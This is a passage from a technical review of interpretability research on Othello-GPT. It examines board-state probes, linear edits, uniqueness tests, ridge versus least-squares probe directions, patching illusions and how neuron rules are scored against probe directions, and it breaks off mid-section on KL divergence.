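Nanda and colleagues could check the direction for one of the three states, "empty", against the network's weights. A square stops being empty when someone plays on it, and the moves are the network's input. They calculated what the first layer's attention heads write into the stream for each move and compared it with the probe's "empty" direction for that square. The average cosine similarity was −0.862, where −1 means exactly opposite directions. The heads therefore write something close to "not empty" for each move played. A probe classifies squares as empty or filled with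 76.8% accuracy before these heads act and 98.9% afterwards.

### Black and white, mine and theirs

Li and colleagues first trained linear probes to classify squares as black, white or empty. These probes misclassified 20.4% to 23.1% of squares, depending on the layer. When Nanda and colleagues tested the same kind of probe, its error rate stayed near 25%.

A probe can score 75% with almost no information about colour. After *t* moves, 60 − *t* squares are empty, which averages about 30 of 64, or 47%, over a full game. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc at random would be right about 73% of the time (47% plus half of the remaining 53%). Li and colleagues' linear probes scored 71% to 73% on a network with random weights, so training the network improved their accuracy by only a few percentage points.

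The failure came from the choice of labels. Let *r* be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let *s* be +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. The disc is black when *r* × *s* is +1. If the stream has a direction for *r*, its value for a black disc is +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's, and the reverse for a white disc, so its average over a whole game is the same for both colours. A linear probe cannot multiply *r* by *s* to recover the colour. Nanda suspects that the non-linear probes of Li and colleagues, which can do this multiplication, used it to reach an error rate of 1.7%.

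Nanda tested the idea by training one linear probe only on Black's turns and another only on White's. Both were highly accurate, and their directions were nearly opposite. Relabelling the squares as mine, theirs and empty lets one probe work for both players. The table gives Nanda and colleagues' results at successive depths in the network, with accuracy for the three board-state probes and F1 for the flipped probe, all in per cent.

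| Depth | Black/white/empty, linear | Black/white/empty, non-linear | Mine/theirs/empty, linear | Flipped, linear (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 90.9 | 74.8 |
| 1 | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 | 85.8 |
| 2 | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 | 91.6 |
| 3 | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 | 94.8 |
| 4 | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 | 96.4 |
| 5 | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 | 97.1 |
| 6 | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 | 96.8 |
| 7 | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 | 96.3 |

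Depth 0 is nominally the stream before the first layer, which contains only the latest move and its place in the sequence. A probe there can barely detect which squares are empty, so an accuracy of 90.9% is not plausible. The mine/theirs column, and perhaps the flipped column, probably starts one layer later than the two black/white columns. This does not affect the trend across layers.

### The flipped and just-played probes

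The flipped probe classifies each square as flipped or not flipped on the latest move. Nanda and colleagues scored it by F1 because flips are rare, and the score rises from 74.8% to 97.1%.

Nanda and colleagues had not expected the network to represent which pieces a move flips. A programmer would normally update the board after each move, and the flips would then be the difference between the old board and the new one. An eight-layer network cannot make 60 such updates in sequence. The researchers took the flipped direction as a clue to how the network computes the board instead.

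Singh and colleagues added a third type of probe, which reads whether a square was the latest move, a feature some neurons respond to. Lin and colleagues had described a neuron in layer 1 that fires when someone has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. The neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as theirs. Without a just-played direction, a comparison based on probes would miss the condition that A4 was the latest move. Singh and colleagues report no accuracy for this probe, but a high score would mean little because the latest move is part of the network's input at that position.

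The five properties (mine, theirs, empty, flipped and just played) are not independent. "Flipped" and "just played" both imply "theirs", so a probe for one property may pick up part of the direction for another.

### A baseline without flips

Some of a probe's accuracy may come from facts that are easy to read off the list of moves. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes measuring this with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the score of the best predictor that uses only a chosen set of simple facts about the input, and the ceiling is the best score possible from the full input. The gap between them is the headroom, and a probe recovers this share of it:

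$$U = \frac{\text{probe score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

In Othello the ceiling is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board. Garg built three floors, none of which simulates flips. The simplest uses the square's position and the move number, and scores 0.62. Adding details of the last four moves raises this to 0.66. The strongest floor also uses whether anyone has played on the square, which player, and how long ago. This amounts to the board as it would look if discs never changed colour, and it scores 0.80. Always choosing the most common state scores 0.46.

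The linear black/white/empty probe scores 0.74, below the strongest floor, so its share of the headroom is −0.30. Everything it gets right could come from disc placement alone. The linear mine/theirs/empty probe scores 0.99, and the strongest floor for those labels is 0.81, so the probe recovers 92% of the headroom.

The contrast is sharper on filled squares, where flips matter. The placement floor is right on about 65% of them, while the mine/theirs probe would be right on about 97% even if all its mistakes were on filled squares. The residual stream must therefore contain the effects of flips in a form that a weighted sum can extract. These effects are hard to work out from the moves, and a probe that detected only who placed each disc would be a poor way to test a rule about who owns it now.

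Garg's non-linear probe for black, white and empty recovers only 45% of the headroom. That figure probably understates what the stream contains, because Garg trained on about 4,700 positions per square, far fewer than earlier researchers. Li and colleagues' best reported error rate, 1.7%, would correspond to about 90% of the headroom.

A floor depends on which facts its predictor is given. Garg notes that a predictor with a rough shortcut for guessing flips would score above 0.80 and reduce the probe's share. Garg did not calculate a floor for the flipped probe, so it is unclear how much of its 97.1% a simple guess based on the latest move could achieve. The method also measures only what a probe can read from the activations, so it cannot show that the network uses the information.

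### Editing the board

To test for use, researchers change the residual stream along a probe's direction and check whether the predicted moves change to match. Li and colleagues did this with their non-linear probe, adjusting the activations step by step until the probe reported a different board. Nanda and colleagues replaced this procedure with a single addition at each layer:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, w_{d}$$

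Here $w_d$ is the direction for the desired state and α sets the size of the edit. They add the "D1 is mine" direction to turn an opponent's disc on D1 into the mover's own, or the "D1 is empty" direction to remove the disc.

The benchmark has 1,000 cases, each with a partial game and an edited board. If the edited board has *N* legal moves, the test compares them with the network's *N* highest-ranked moves. Each illegal move predicted and each legal move missed counts as an error. For example, if C0, C5, F2 and G6 are legal after the edit and the network's top four are C0, C5, F2 and H1, the test counts two errors, one for predicting H1 and one for missing G6. The two sets are always the same size, so each wrong move adds two errors.

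| Edit | Errors without editing | Errors after a linear edit |
|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's owner | 2.723 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Change a disc's owner or remove it, after move 30 | 1.988 | 0.112 |
| Subtract the flipped direction | 1.686 | 0.486 |

The middle column compares the network's unedited predictions with the edited board, so it shows how much the edit should change the predictions. An average of 0.10 errors means 0.05 wrong moves per case, so at least 95% of the cases had no error. The non-linear method of Li and colleagues leaves 0.12 errors, so the simpler edit is at least as accurate. Li and colleagues also tried boards that no legal game can reach, for which the network could hardly have memorised the legal moves. Their edits still reduced the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06.

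For the flipped test, Nanda and colleagues picked a disc that had just flipped and subtracted its flipped direction. They then scored the model's predictions against a board where that disc had not flipped. The subtraction removed 71% of the errors, compared with 96% for changes of owner, and up to a quarter of the cases may still have contained a wrong move. The starting figure was also lower because these edits changed the legal moves less.

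The flipped result has another weakness. If the flipped direction partly overlaps with "theirs minus mine", subtracting it also shifts the disc's owner from theirs toward mine. Without the flip, the disc would be mine, so this shift alone could improve the predictions even if nothing in the network responded to flips themselves. Nanda and colleagues did not separate these effects. One could separate them by removing from the flipped direction whatever it shares with the owner directions and then repeating the edit.

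Even the successful edits had to be large or repeated across layers. Nanda and colleagues had to edit several layers before the predictions changed reliably. In an example from Li and colleagues, the layer after an edit restored the disc's original colour, and the change lasted only when they repeated it at later layers. In case studies, Nanda changed a single layer and had to adjust the size of the edit by hand, multiplying the existing value by factors of up to 16. Moves that an edit made legal also tended to remain less probable than moves that had been legal all along.

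Later studies have used the same kind of edit with stricter conditions. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) accepts an edited board only if it is a legal position and its legal moves differ from those of the original board. *MetaOthello* (2026) repeats the edits on networks trained on variants of Othello and cautions that editing every layer may be a stronger intervention than necessary.

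The network may not rely only on the board directions to predict moves. Nanda and colleagues recorded the earliest layer at which the probes decoded the whole board correctly and the earliest layer at which the network's top *N* moves were all legal. If the network always worked out the board first, the probes would decode the board no later than the layer at which the moves became legal. From about move 30 onwards, the moves were often legal at an earlier layer than the board was decoded, and increasingly so as the game went on. The pattern remained when they required the probes to decode only 90% of the board, or only the squares that made the moves legal. Late in the game, when most squares are full, a simpler test may often be enough, such as whether an empty square has the mover's discs around it. Yet edits to the board still worked after move 30, so the network seems to use the board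 then too.

### The uniqueness test

An edit can show that a direction affects the predictions, but the network may also store the same information elsewhere. To look for other copies, Singh and colleagues trained a probe for each square on the stream after layer 5, using 50,000 games. The probes were 99.4% accurate on 10,000 further games. The team then set the stream's components along each probe's two difference directions to zero and trained new probes on what remained. The new probes were 33% accurate, which the team describes as no better than random. They concluded that the representation of the board is unique.

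The 33% score is oddly low. A trained probe with no useful information should beat the 33% expected from random guessing among three classes, because the classes are not equally common. It would score about 47% by always answering "empty". Nanda and colleagues reached 61.8% without activations by choosing the most common state for each square at each move number.

The 33% has at least two possible explanations. It may be an average over the three classes, with each class counting equally. A probe that always answers "empty" would then score exactly one third, because it would be right on all of one class and none of the other two. Or training may have failed, leaving the new probe's answers close to arbitrary. The description of the test is not enough to tell which is right. Nanda and colleagues' results are similarly puzzling. Their probes scored 34% to 37% on a network with random weights,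 although Li and colleagues had obtained more than 70% from such a network.

Neither explanation fully accounts for the result. As described, the test removes two directions for one square and leaves the directions for other squares in place. The number of empty squares elsewhere indicates how far the game has progressed, and a square is more likely to be empty early on. A well-trained probe could use this to do better than always giving the same answer, even if each class is weighted equally. Accuracy figures for each class would help show how much information the test removed.

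A complete loss of accuracy would not prove that the representation is unique either. Suppose the network stores the same value *f* in two coordinates, so the stream is (*f*, *f*). A probe with a penalty on large weights would weight both coordinates equally, so its direction would be (1, 1). Setting the component along that direction to zero leaves (0, 0), and the new probe fails. The test would indicate one representation even though there were two copies, and a neuron could read only the first copy while its neighbour reads the second.

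Othello-GPT could plausibly contain redundant copies of this kind. Li and colleagues trained it with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training and so favors networks that keep backups. Nanda saw signs of such backups and doubted that each feature has exactly one dimension.

### Accurate probes that do not steer

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) explain how a linear probe can be extremely accurate and still point in a direction that has almost no effect on the network. They analyze regression probes, which predict a continuous number, *f*, from the activations. Ordinary least squares chooses the weights that minimize the squared error. Ridge regression adds a penalty to this error, equal to λ times the sum of the squared weights.

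The effect of the penalty is easiest to see after splitting the activations into principal components, perpendicular directions along which the values are uncorrelated. The probe's weight on each direction *v* is then a separate calculation. With the activations and the target centred on zero, *z* the activation's value along *v*, and *n* samples, the weight *w* minimises

$$\sum_j (w z_j - f_j)^2 + \lambda w^2$$

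Setting the derivative to zero and dividing by *n* gives

$$w = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(z,f)}{\sigma_v^2 + \lambda/n}$$

where $\sigma_v^2$ is the variance along *v*. Without a penalty, the denominator is just the variance. A direction in which the activations hardly vary therefore gets a large weight if it has even a slight covariance with the target. Sampling noise alone supplies a covariance of about $\sigma_v\sigma_f/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma_f$ is the target's standard deviation, and the resulting weight, $\sigma_f/(\sigma_v\sqrt{n})$, grows without limit as the variance shrinks.

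In an invented case with 10,000 samples, the target has a standard deviation of 1. The network uses a direction with a standard deviation of 2 and a covariance of 1 with the target. A second direction has no real relation to the target and a standard deviation of 0.001, but noise gives it a covariance of about 0.00001. Least squares divides each covariance by the direction's variance, so the useful direction gets a weight of 0.25 and the useless one gets 10. If the penalty adds 0.1 to both denominators, the weights become 0.24 and 0.0001. Without the penalty, an edit along the probe's weights would mostly push the activations in the useless direction.

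Emneby and colleagues tested this on two networks. The first is a small transformer trained on sequences from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between three hidden states and emits symbols. The best prediction of the next symbol depends on the probabilities of the three states, which researchers can calculate exactly. The probes read these probabilities from the activations, and the interventions are meant to change them. The second network is the language model Llama-2-7B, where the probes read a person's year of birth after the model has processed the name. The interventions replace one person's value along the probe's direction with another's, and a successful swap moves the predicted decade of birth towards the second person's.

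As a reference, Emneby and colleagues used Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), which searches for the directions that work best in interventions, regardless of how well they predict the target. They also fitted ridge probes with a range of penalties and kept the one whose interventions worked best. Both error columns below show mean squared errors.

| Network | Direction | Prediction error | Error after intervention | Variance along direction | Angle to DAS |
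|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Least squares | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.000000012 | 89.8° |
| | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.10 | 28.9° |
| | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.72 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| | Ridge | 0.251 | 7.07 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| | DAS | 0.689 | 6.42 | 8.28 | 0° |

In both networks, the least-squares probe predicts the target most accurately, but interventions with it work worst. For Llama-2-7B, its intervention error is 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The ridge probes predict less accurately, but interventions with them work nearly as well as those with DAS. Their directions are also much closer to the DAS directions, although the probes were fitted only to predict the target.

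Testing a probe on new data does not always expose the problem. It did when Emneby and colleagues held back a fifth of the Llama data, where the least-squares probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38. But on held-out sequences for the small transformer, the least-squares probe still predicted about ten times better than the ridge probe and had almost no effect on the output. Sampling noise could not explain the result, because the main experiment on that network used every possible sequence of up to eight symbols. Some directions had a small but real covariance with the target that the network did not use.

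As the penalty λ increases, prediction error rises steadily, while intervention error first falls and then rises, so a larger penalty is not always better. Ridge regression also does not simply choose the direction with the most variance. The best ridge probe for Llama-2-7B largely ignored the top component, whose variance was about 6,700 times the variance along the probe's direction. The theory explains why least squares can fail, but it does not guarantee that ridge regression finds the direction a network uses.

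These results cover regression on continuous targets. The board-state, flipped and just-played probes are classifiers, and Emneby and colleagues leave the theory for classification to future work. Nanda and colleagues also trained their classifiers with weight decay, which limits large weights much as a ridge penalty does, though they did not use interventions to choose its strength. The edits along the board-state directions are direct evidence that this failure did not occur for those directions. Singh and colleagues report no edits along the just-played direction, so it lacks this evidence.

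### Edits that succeed for the wrong reason

An edit can also fail in the opposite way, by changing the output as expected even though the network does not normally use the edited direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) call this an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* They study subspace activation patching, which copies an activation's value along chosen directions from one input to another. The birth-year swaps of Emneby and colleagues are an example of this kind of patching.

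An example with two coordinates shows how this can happen. The first coordinate is +1 or −1 depending on some property, but no later part of the network uses it. Later parts do use the second coordinate, but it is always 0 on ordinary inputs. Copying either coordinate from one input to another therefore doesn't change the output. Suppose we instead patch along the diagonal direction, *v* = (1, 1)/√2, from an input with activation (1, 0) into one with activation (−1, 0). Their values along *v* are +1/√2 and −1/√2, so the patch adds √2 times *v*, which is (1, 1), and the result is (0, 1). The second coordinate is now nonzero, so the output changes as if the network had been using the property. Makelov and colleagues call this a dormant parallel pathway.

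Makelov and colleagues argue that a successful subspace patch needs further evidence before it can show which directions a network uses, though they do not reject the method. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) show that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition, so a test based on it can reject good explanations. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches, but still credit the examples with advancing the field. The two groups disagree mainly about what should count as an illusion and how often one occurs, and the arithmetic of the two-coordinate case is correct whichever group is right.

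The illusion is related to the weakness of least squares because ordinary data places few constraints on a probe's weights along directions that hardly vary, and a dormant pathway is such a direction. An edit along the probe fails if the network ignores that direction, but can succeed misleadingly if later layers respond to it. Emneby and colleagues reduced this risk by copying values that occur naturally along each direction, but such a patch can still produce an unnatural combination, as in the two-coordinate case.

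The Othello edits are open to the same concern, because researchers choose their size and repeat them at several layers. An illusion is less likely for the board-state directions, partly because Nanda and colleagues fitted the probes to the board and did not search for directions that would steer the output. The effects are also very specific. Changing one disc makes some moves legal and others illegal, depending on the discs around it, and the edited network gets nearly all of these right. To produce the same effects, a dormant pathway would have to combine with the rest of the board in the same way as the normal representation. The evidence for the flipped direction is weaker here too, because its edits leave almost five times as many errors and may work partly by changing the disc's owner.

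## Comparing a rule with what the probes say the neuron reads

Researchers can compare a neuron's input weights with the probe directions to see which facts about the board the neuron responds to. Nanda interpreted neuron 1393 in layer 5 this way, and Singh and colleagues turned the idea into a score for how well a rule agrees with a neuron's weights. This score gives information that fit scores don't, because tree fitting never uses the weights.

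### From weights to a set of features

Singh and colleagues measure how closely a neuron's input weights line up with a probe direction *d* by their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(w_{\text{in}}, d) = \frac{w_{\text{in}}\cdot d}{\lVert w_{\text{in}}\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

The result is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Dividing by both lengths removes the effect of a neuron having large weights. Each square has five directions (mine, empty, theirs, flipped and just played), which makes 320 similarities per neuron, one for each board feature that the trees use.

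The neuron's reference set then consists of every feature whose similarity is more than two standard deviations above or below the mean. Strongly negative values count because they also show that the neuron depends on the feature. For example, a neuron whose weights point against "D1 is mine" activates less when D1 is mine.

The cutoff depends on the neuron's own similarities. Suppose a neuron has a similarity of 0.4 with each of three features, and its similarities with the other 317 scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.04. The three large values raise the overall standard deviation to about 0.055, so a positive similarity must exceed about 0.115 to pass. The three features pass, and about two of the others pass by chance. If the neuron also responds weakly to a fourth feature, with a similarity of 0.1, that feature misses the cutoff.

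### Containment and the Jaccard index

Let $F_{\text{probe}}$ be the reference set and $F_{\text{method}}$ the top-ranked features from a tree or another method. Singh and colleagues compare the two sets with two scores:

$$C = \frac{|F_{\text{method}} \cap F_{\text{probe}}|}{|F_{\text{probe}}|}, \qquad J = \frac{|F_{\text{method}} \cap F_{\text{probe}}|}{|F_{\text{method}} \cup F_{\text{probe}}|}$$

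Containment, *C*, is the share of features in the reference set that the method found. The Jaccard index, *J*, is the number of features the two sets share divided by the number of distinct features across both, so it also falls when the method lists features outside the reference set.

The table compares two possible lists of features for a hypothetical neuron that follows the rule "C0 is empty AND D1 is theirs AND E2 is mine". The neuron's reference set has five features: "C0 is empty", "D1 is theirs", "D1 is mine", "E2 is mine" and "E2 is theirs".

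| Features listed | Matches | Containment | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three in the rule | 3 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| The three in the rule, "E2 is theirs" and six features outside the reference set | 4 | 4/5 = 0.80 | 4/11 = 0.36 |

Containment favours the longer list, even though six of its ten features are wrong. The Jaccard index favours the shorter one.

The correct rule scores only 0.60 because the reference set has two entries for D1 and two for E2. Such pairs are likely with a board-state probe. Its predictions depend only on the differences between its three lists of weights, so training with a penalty on large weights tends to make the lists add up to zero. A neuron's products with the three lists then also add up to zero, so a large positive product with "D1 is theirs" requires a negative one with "D1 is mine", "D1 is empty" or both. A rule needs to mention only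 one of these features, but it loses points for leaving out the others.

Also, neither score depends on how a rule uses its features. Changing "D1 is theirs" to "D1 is not theirs" leaves both scores unchanged because the two conditions involve the same feature. Replacing every AND in a rule with OR also leaves them unchanged.

### How the methods compared

Trees had the highest containment and Jaccard index, ahead of lasso and RIPPER. Singh and colleagues show these scores in a chart but don't give the values in the text.

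The comparison depends partly on how each method ranks its features. For lasso, Singh and colleagues used the features with the largest coefficients. RIPPER's ordered rules carry no weights, so they gave each feature *f* a weight of

$$w(f) = \sum_{r \,:\, f \in r} F_1 \times \frac{1}{|r|} \times \frac{1}{\text{rank}(r)^{0.7}}$$

Here |r| is the number of conditions in rule *r*, and F1 is the score of the neuron's whole classifier. A feature that appears only in the first rule, alongside two others, gets a third of the F1 score. If it appeared only in the second rule, again alongside two others, it would get about a fifth. Singh and colleagues then kept the features whose weights were at least two standard deviations above the mean. F1 is the same for all of a neuron's features, so it does not affect which of them are kept.

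Lasso may score lower because it predicts the activation after GELU, which brings strongly negative sums close to zero. Lasso and the first step of a neuron are both weighted sums, but if a neuron fires only when three conditions hold, its activation is near zero at most positions, and the coefficients that best fit those positions can differ from the neuron's weights. Lasso also tends to keep one of several correlated features and drop the rest, while the reference set can include them all.

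The trees led on both scores, so they did not win simply by listing extra wrong features, which would have lowered their Jaccard index. They could still have benefited from the length of their lists. A tree of depth four has at most 15 splits, so it can use up to 15 different features. If the reference set has 15 features and a method lists only three, neither score can exceed 0.2, even if all three are correct.

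Singh and colleagues also trained trees on the network's own representation of the board. Each feature was the residual stream's projection along a probe direction, rather than a true-or-false value. These trees performed about as well as those trained on the true board, and the team used the true-board trees in later experiments for simplicity.

This result is reassuring, but we would expect it in nearly any case where the neurons follow the board, because the probes read the board almost perfectly and so the two kinds of tree received almost the same information. Positions where the probe is wrong about a square are more informative. If a neuron reads the probe's direction, its activation should follow the probe's mistake and not the true board. At 99.4% accuracy such mistakes are rare, but the probe would still misread a typical square about 2,100 times over 6,000 games, which is enough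 to study. Singh and colleagues do not report whether activations follow the probe or the true board in these cases.

### Agreement by chance

In a normal distribution, about 4.6% of values lie more than two standard deviations from the mean. If a neuron's 320 similarities followed this distribution, about 15 would pass the cutoff even if the neuron had random weights. Nearly every neuron therefore gets a reference set, so having one is not evidence that a neuron reads the board. Lin and colleagues found neurons, such as neuron 18 in layer 0, that fire according to the move number regardless of which moves were played. The method would probably assign board features to these neurons too.

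A method that picks *m* of the 320 features at random finds *m*/320 of the reference set on average. The table gives this chance level and the best possible score for a reference set of 15 features. The chance values for the Jaccard index are approximate.

| Features listed | Containment by chance | Best possible containment | Jaccard by chance | Best possible Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
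| 15 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| 320 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

For lists as short as a tree's, random picks would hardly ever match, so a containment of 0.3 would be far above this baseline. But the baseline is too easy to beat, partly because some features never vary, which makes them useless to a tree, yet can still be picked at random. The four centre squares are never empty, so nobody plays on them, and a disc in a corner can never flip. Many neurons may also respond to the same features. If much of layer 5 responds to whether edge squares are empty, for instance, a rule learned for one neuron will partly match the reference set of another.

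A better baseline would score each rule against the reference set of a different neuron in the same layer. The difference between that score and the rule's score on its own neuron would show how much of the agreement is specific to the neuron. Singh and colleagues compare the trees with lasso and RIPPER, but they report neither this baseline nor scores for neurons with random weights. Their results are therefore better evidence for the ranking of the three methods than for any particular level of agreement.

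### The probe features as ground truth

Singh and colleagues treat the probe-derived features as a "reference ground truth", citing earlier work and their own analyses, which they say confirm that the features are stable and distinct. These are good reasons to trust the directions as a description of the board in the residual stream. They don't establish that the two-standard-deviation set correctly lists what a particular neuron reads, and the set can be right for some neurons and wrong for others.

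The comparison is limited because the probes cover only part of the residual stream. Nanda calculated that the board-state directions account for 64% of the input weights of neuron 1393, and warned that without a check of this kind the similarities could be "entirely spurious". That share is well above chance, since the 128 board-state directions would account for only about 25% of a random vector, measured by squared length. But about a third of the neuron's weights lie outside these directions, and Nanda had picked the neuron because it looked interesting. Adding the flipped and just-played directions brings the total to as many as 256 dimensions, which would account for up to half of a random vector. A 64% share would therefore be less impressive if it took all five types of direction to reach it.

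The directions also overlap, which Nanda notes can lead to double counting. Suppose the directions for "D1 is theirs" and "D1 flipped" have a cosine similarity of 0.6. A neuron that reads only the first, with a similarity of 0.5, will then have a similarity of 0.3 with the second, and both can pass the cutoff. A rule that wrongly names "D1 flipped" would count as a match, so this check can confuse correlated features, just as fit scores can. One remedy is to fit the neuron's weights to all the directions at once, which divides the credit between them. Another is to remove the overlap first. Maar (2025) did this in an analysis of attention heads in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, making the flipped direction perpendicular to the "theirs" direction.

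A probe direction can overlap with the direction that raises a square's logit, as well as with another board feature. Nanda found several neurons in layer 4 whose output weights closely matched the probe's "empty" directions, which suggested that each neuron computed whether one square was empty. This was odd, because that fact is easy to compute and should be available much earlier. The neurons' output weights were even closer to the directions that raise the squares' logits, with cosine similarities of about 0.8 to 0.9. Since a legal move must be on an empty square, the probe had probably learned to use a high logit for a square as a sign that it was empty.

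The same overlap can mislead someone who examines input weights. A neuron in layer 6 that appears to read "C0 is empty" might instead respond to an earlier neuron's signal that C0 is a legal move. A rule that includes "C0 is empty" would match the weights in either case.

Knowing exactly which features a neuron reads is not enough to determine how it combines them. If each of three conditions adds 1 to the total, the neuron computes an AND with a bias of −2 and an OR with a bias of −0.5. Cosine similarity does not use the bias, so the two neurons would have identical reference sets.

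Nanda's neuron shows that an explanation can name the right squares without giving the full rule. Nanda plotted the neuron's activations with and without the pattern on C0, D1 and E2. Nearly all the high activations occurred when the pattern was present, but the activation was negative at many other positions with the pattern. The pattern was therefore not sufficient for strong firing. Nanda suspected that the rule was missing a detail, but the three squares would still score well on agreement.

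### Reading and writing

Like fit scores, containment and the Jaccard index don't use a neuron's output weights. This was a problem in the F1 ranking for "G2 is flipped", where only two of the top four neurons write "G2 is theirs".

Singh and colleagues compared this ranking with one based on direct attribution, which identifies neurons that write "G2 is theirs" when G2 flips. Different neurons rank highly under the two methods. For example, a neuron might fire on every G2 flip and equally often on F2 flips, never on both at once, and strongly write "theirs" for both squares. Only half of its firings involve a G2 flip, so its F1 for "G2 is flipped" is 0.67. A neuron that fires on every G2 flip and at no other time, but writes something unrelated, would score 1. The F1 ranking places this second neuron above the first, while the attribution ranking reverses the order. Someone looking for the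 neurons that update G2 would want the attribution ranking.

Neuron 421 in layer 1, which marks B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs" after a move on A4, shows that a neuron can read something very different from what it writes. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, a case study that Lin and colleagues cite for this neuron, starts from a single position where the model changes its estimate of who owns C4. The probe gives "mine" and "theirs" about equal probability after layer 0, but correctly classifies C4 as "theirs" after layer 1. Most of the change comes from the layer's MLP block, and neuron 421 makes the largest contribution.

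The case study then traces why the neuron fired. Much of its input came from signals that someone had just played A4, including the output of a layer 0 neuron that detects a disc on that square. This suggested a simple rule: when someone plays A4, mark the squares below it as theirs. The rule is often right because playing A4 may flip the discs below it. But if the move flips discs only in other directions, the squares below can be empty or mine.

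The case study tested the rule on 50 games. In 13, B4 or C4 was not theirs after the move on A4. The neuron did not fire in the six games where one of the squares was empty, but it fired in the seven where both were occupied and at least one was mine. It therefore seems to detect that both squares are occupied, regardless of who owns them. In those seven games, the neuron pushed the model's estimate the wrong way, but later processing corrected the error, and the probe gave the right owner by layer 4 at the latest.

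A rule based on what the neuron writes would be "A4 was just played AND B4 is theirs AND C4 is theirs". At the 50 positions where A4 was just played, this rule predicts 37 of the neuron's 44 firings and has no false positives, for an F1 of 0.91. The rule "A4 was just played AND B4 is occupied AND C4 is occupied" gets all 50 right. The first rule suggests that information about who owns the discs is already available to the neuron, while the second suggests that what the neuron writes about ownership is a guess based on which squares are occupied.

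Input weights could in principle help to choose between these rules. If the neuron responds to ownership, its weights should separate theirs from mine, and if it responds to occupancy, they should separate empty from both. But the case study found that information about B4 reaches neuron 421 indirectly. Three attention heads in layer 0 detect whether anyone has played B4. If nobody has, neuron 377 in layer 0 fires, and its output keeps neuron 421 from firing. Neuron 421's weights must therefore point against the output of neuron 377. Unless that output also lies close to the probe's "B4 is empty" direction, the reference set will leave out B4, even though an empty B4 is enough to silence neuron 421. The case study did not trace the corresponding mechanism for C4.

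The probe directions are also less certain in layer 1, because the case study used Nanda's layer 6 probe, which already worked less well at layer 3. A low similarity in layer 1 could mean that the neuron does not read the feature, or that early layers represent the feature along a somewhat different direction.

Even an accurate rule for neuron 421 explains only a modest part of the update to C4. In the original position, the neuron contributes about 37% of the change, and the move on A4 accounts for about 60% of the neuron's activation, so the simple rule explains roughly 22% of the change. Two other neurons in the layer, which also fire rarely and mark squares below A4 as "theirs", contribute another 30%.

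Maar warns about generalising from clean examples. The input weights of neuron 1411 in layer 1 suggested that it fires when a disc on F5, G6 or H7 completes a diagonal ending at C2. Its output weights marked D3, which lies on that diagonal, as flipped and theirs. Maar defined a family of such flipping rules, each with an end square, a direction and a number of discs to flip. Maar then matched neurons to the rules by comparing average activations over 10,000 games. If these neurons did the flipping, keeping only the neurons whose rules applied at each move should have preserved the model's record of flipped discs.

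This worked for the original example, but not in general. The result was no better than setting every neuron to its average, except in later layers, where many neurons matched a rule and so stayed active. Maar takes this as mild evidence against individual neurons carrying out readable rules, but notes that the experiment covered a narrow set of rules and that the code may have contained a bug. The failure shows that a few neurons with tidy weights are weak evidence for how a whole layer works. The reading of neuron 1411's weights may still be correct, because the experiment matched neurons to rules by their activations, not their weights.

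## Replacing neurons with their rules

If a rule captures everything about a neuron that affects the network's output, the network should still predict legal moves when the rule's predictions replace the neuron's activations. Singh and colleagues tested this in Othello-GPT by replacing the activations of many neurons with the predictions of regression trees. Unlike fit scores and probe agreement, this test depends on the neurons' output weights.

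### How the replacement works

The team selected the neurons whose trees have an R-squared above 0.7. At every position, each tree predicts its neuron's activation from the true board, and the neuron adds this prediction *â* times w_out to the residual stream instead of its actual activation *a* times w_out. The attention heads and the remaining neurons run as usual on the altered stream. In layer 5, this replaces the activations of 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

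Singh and colleagues did this in progressively more layers, starting from either the front or the back of the network. The first three layers are 0, 1 and 2, and the last three are 4, 5 and 6 because the researchers left out layer 7.

For comparison, they also set the same neurons to 0 (zero ablation) or to their averages (mean ablation). Mean ablation keeps a neuron's usual contribution but removes everything that depends on the position.

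Zero ablation, mean ablation and replacement with a tree can all be compared by squared error, because a constant is also a predictor, though a poor one. For a neuron whose activation is 1 at 10% of positions and 0 elsewhere, zero ablation has an average squared error of 0.1, and mean ablation has an error of 0.09, which is the neuron's variance. A tree with an R-squared of 0.7 has an error of 0.027. Every selected tree therefore has less than 30% of the error of mean ablation, at least on positions like those used to score it. We should expect the trees to do less damage than the constants, so the useful result is the size of the difference.

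### Legal moves and KL divergence

Singh and colleagues measured the damage in two ways. The first is legal-move accuracy. In a position with *K* legal moves, the network is accurate if its *K* highest-ranked squares are all legal.

The second measure, KL divergence, compares the network's whole probability distribution before and after the intervention. If square *i* has probability $p_i$ before and $q_i$ after, then

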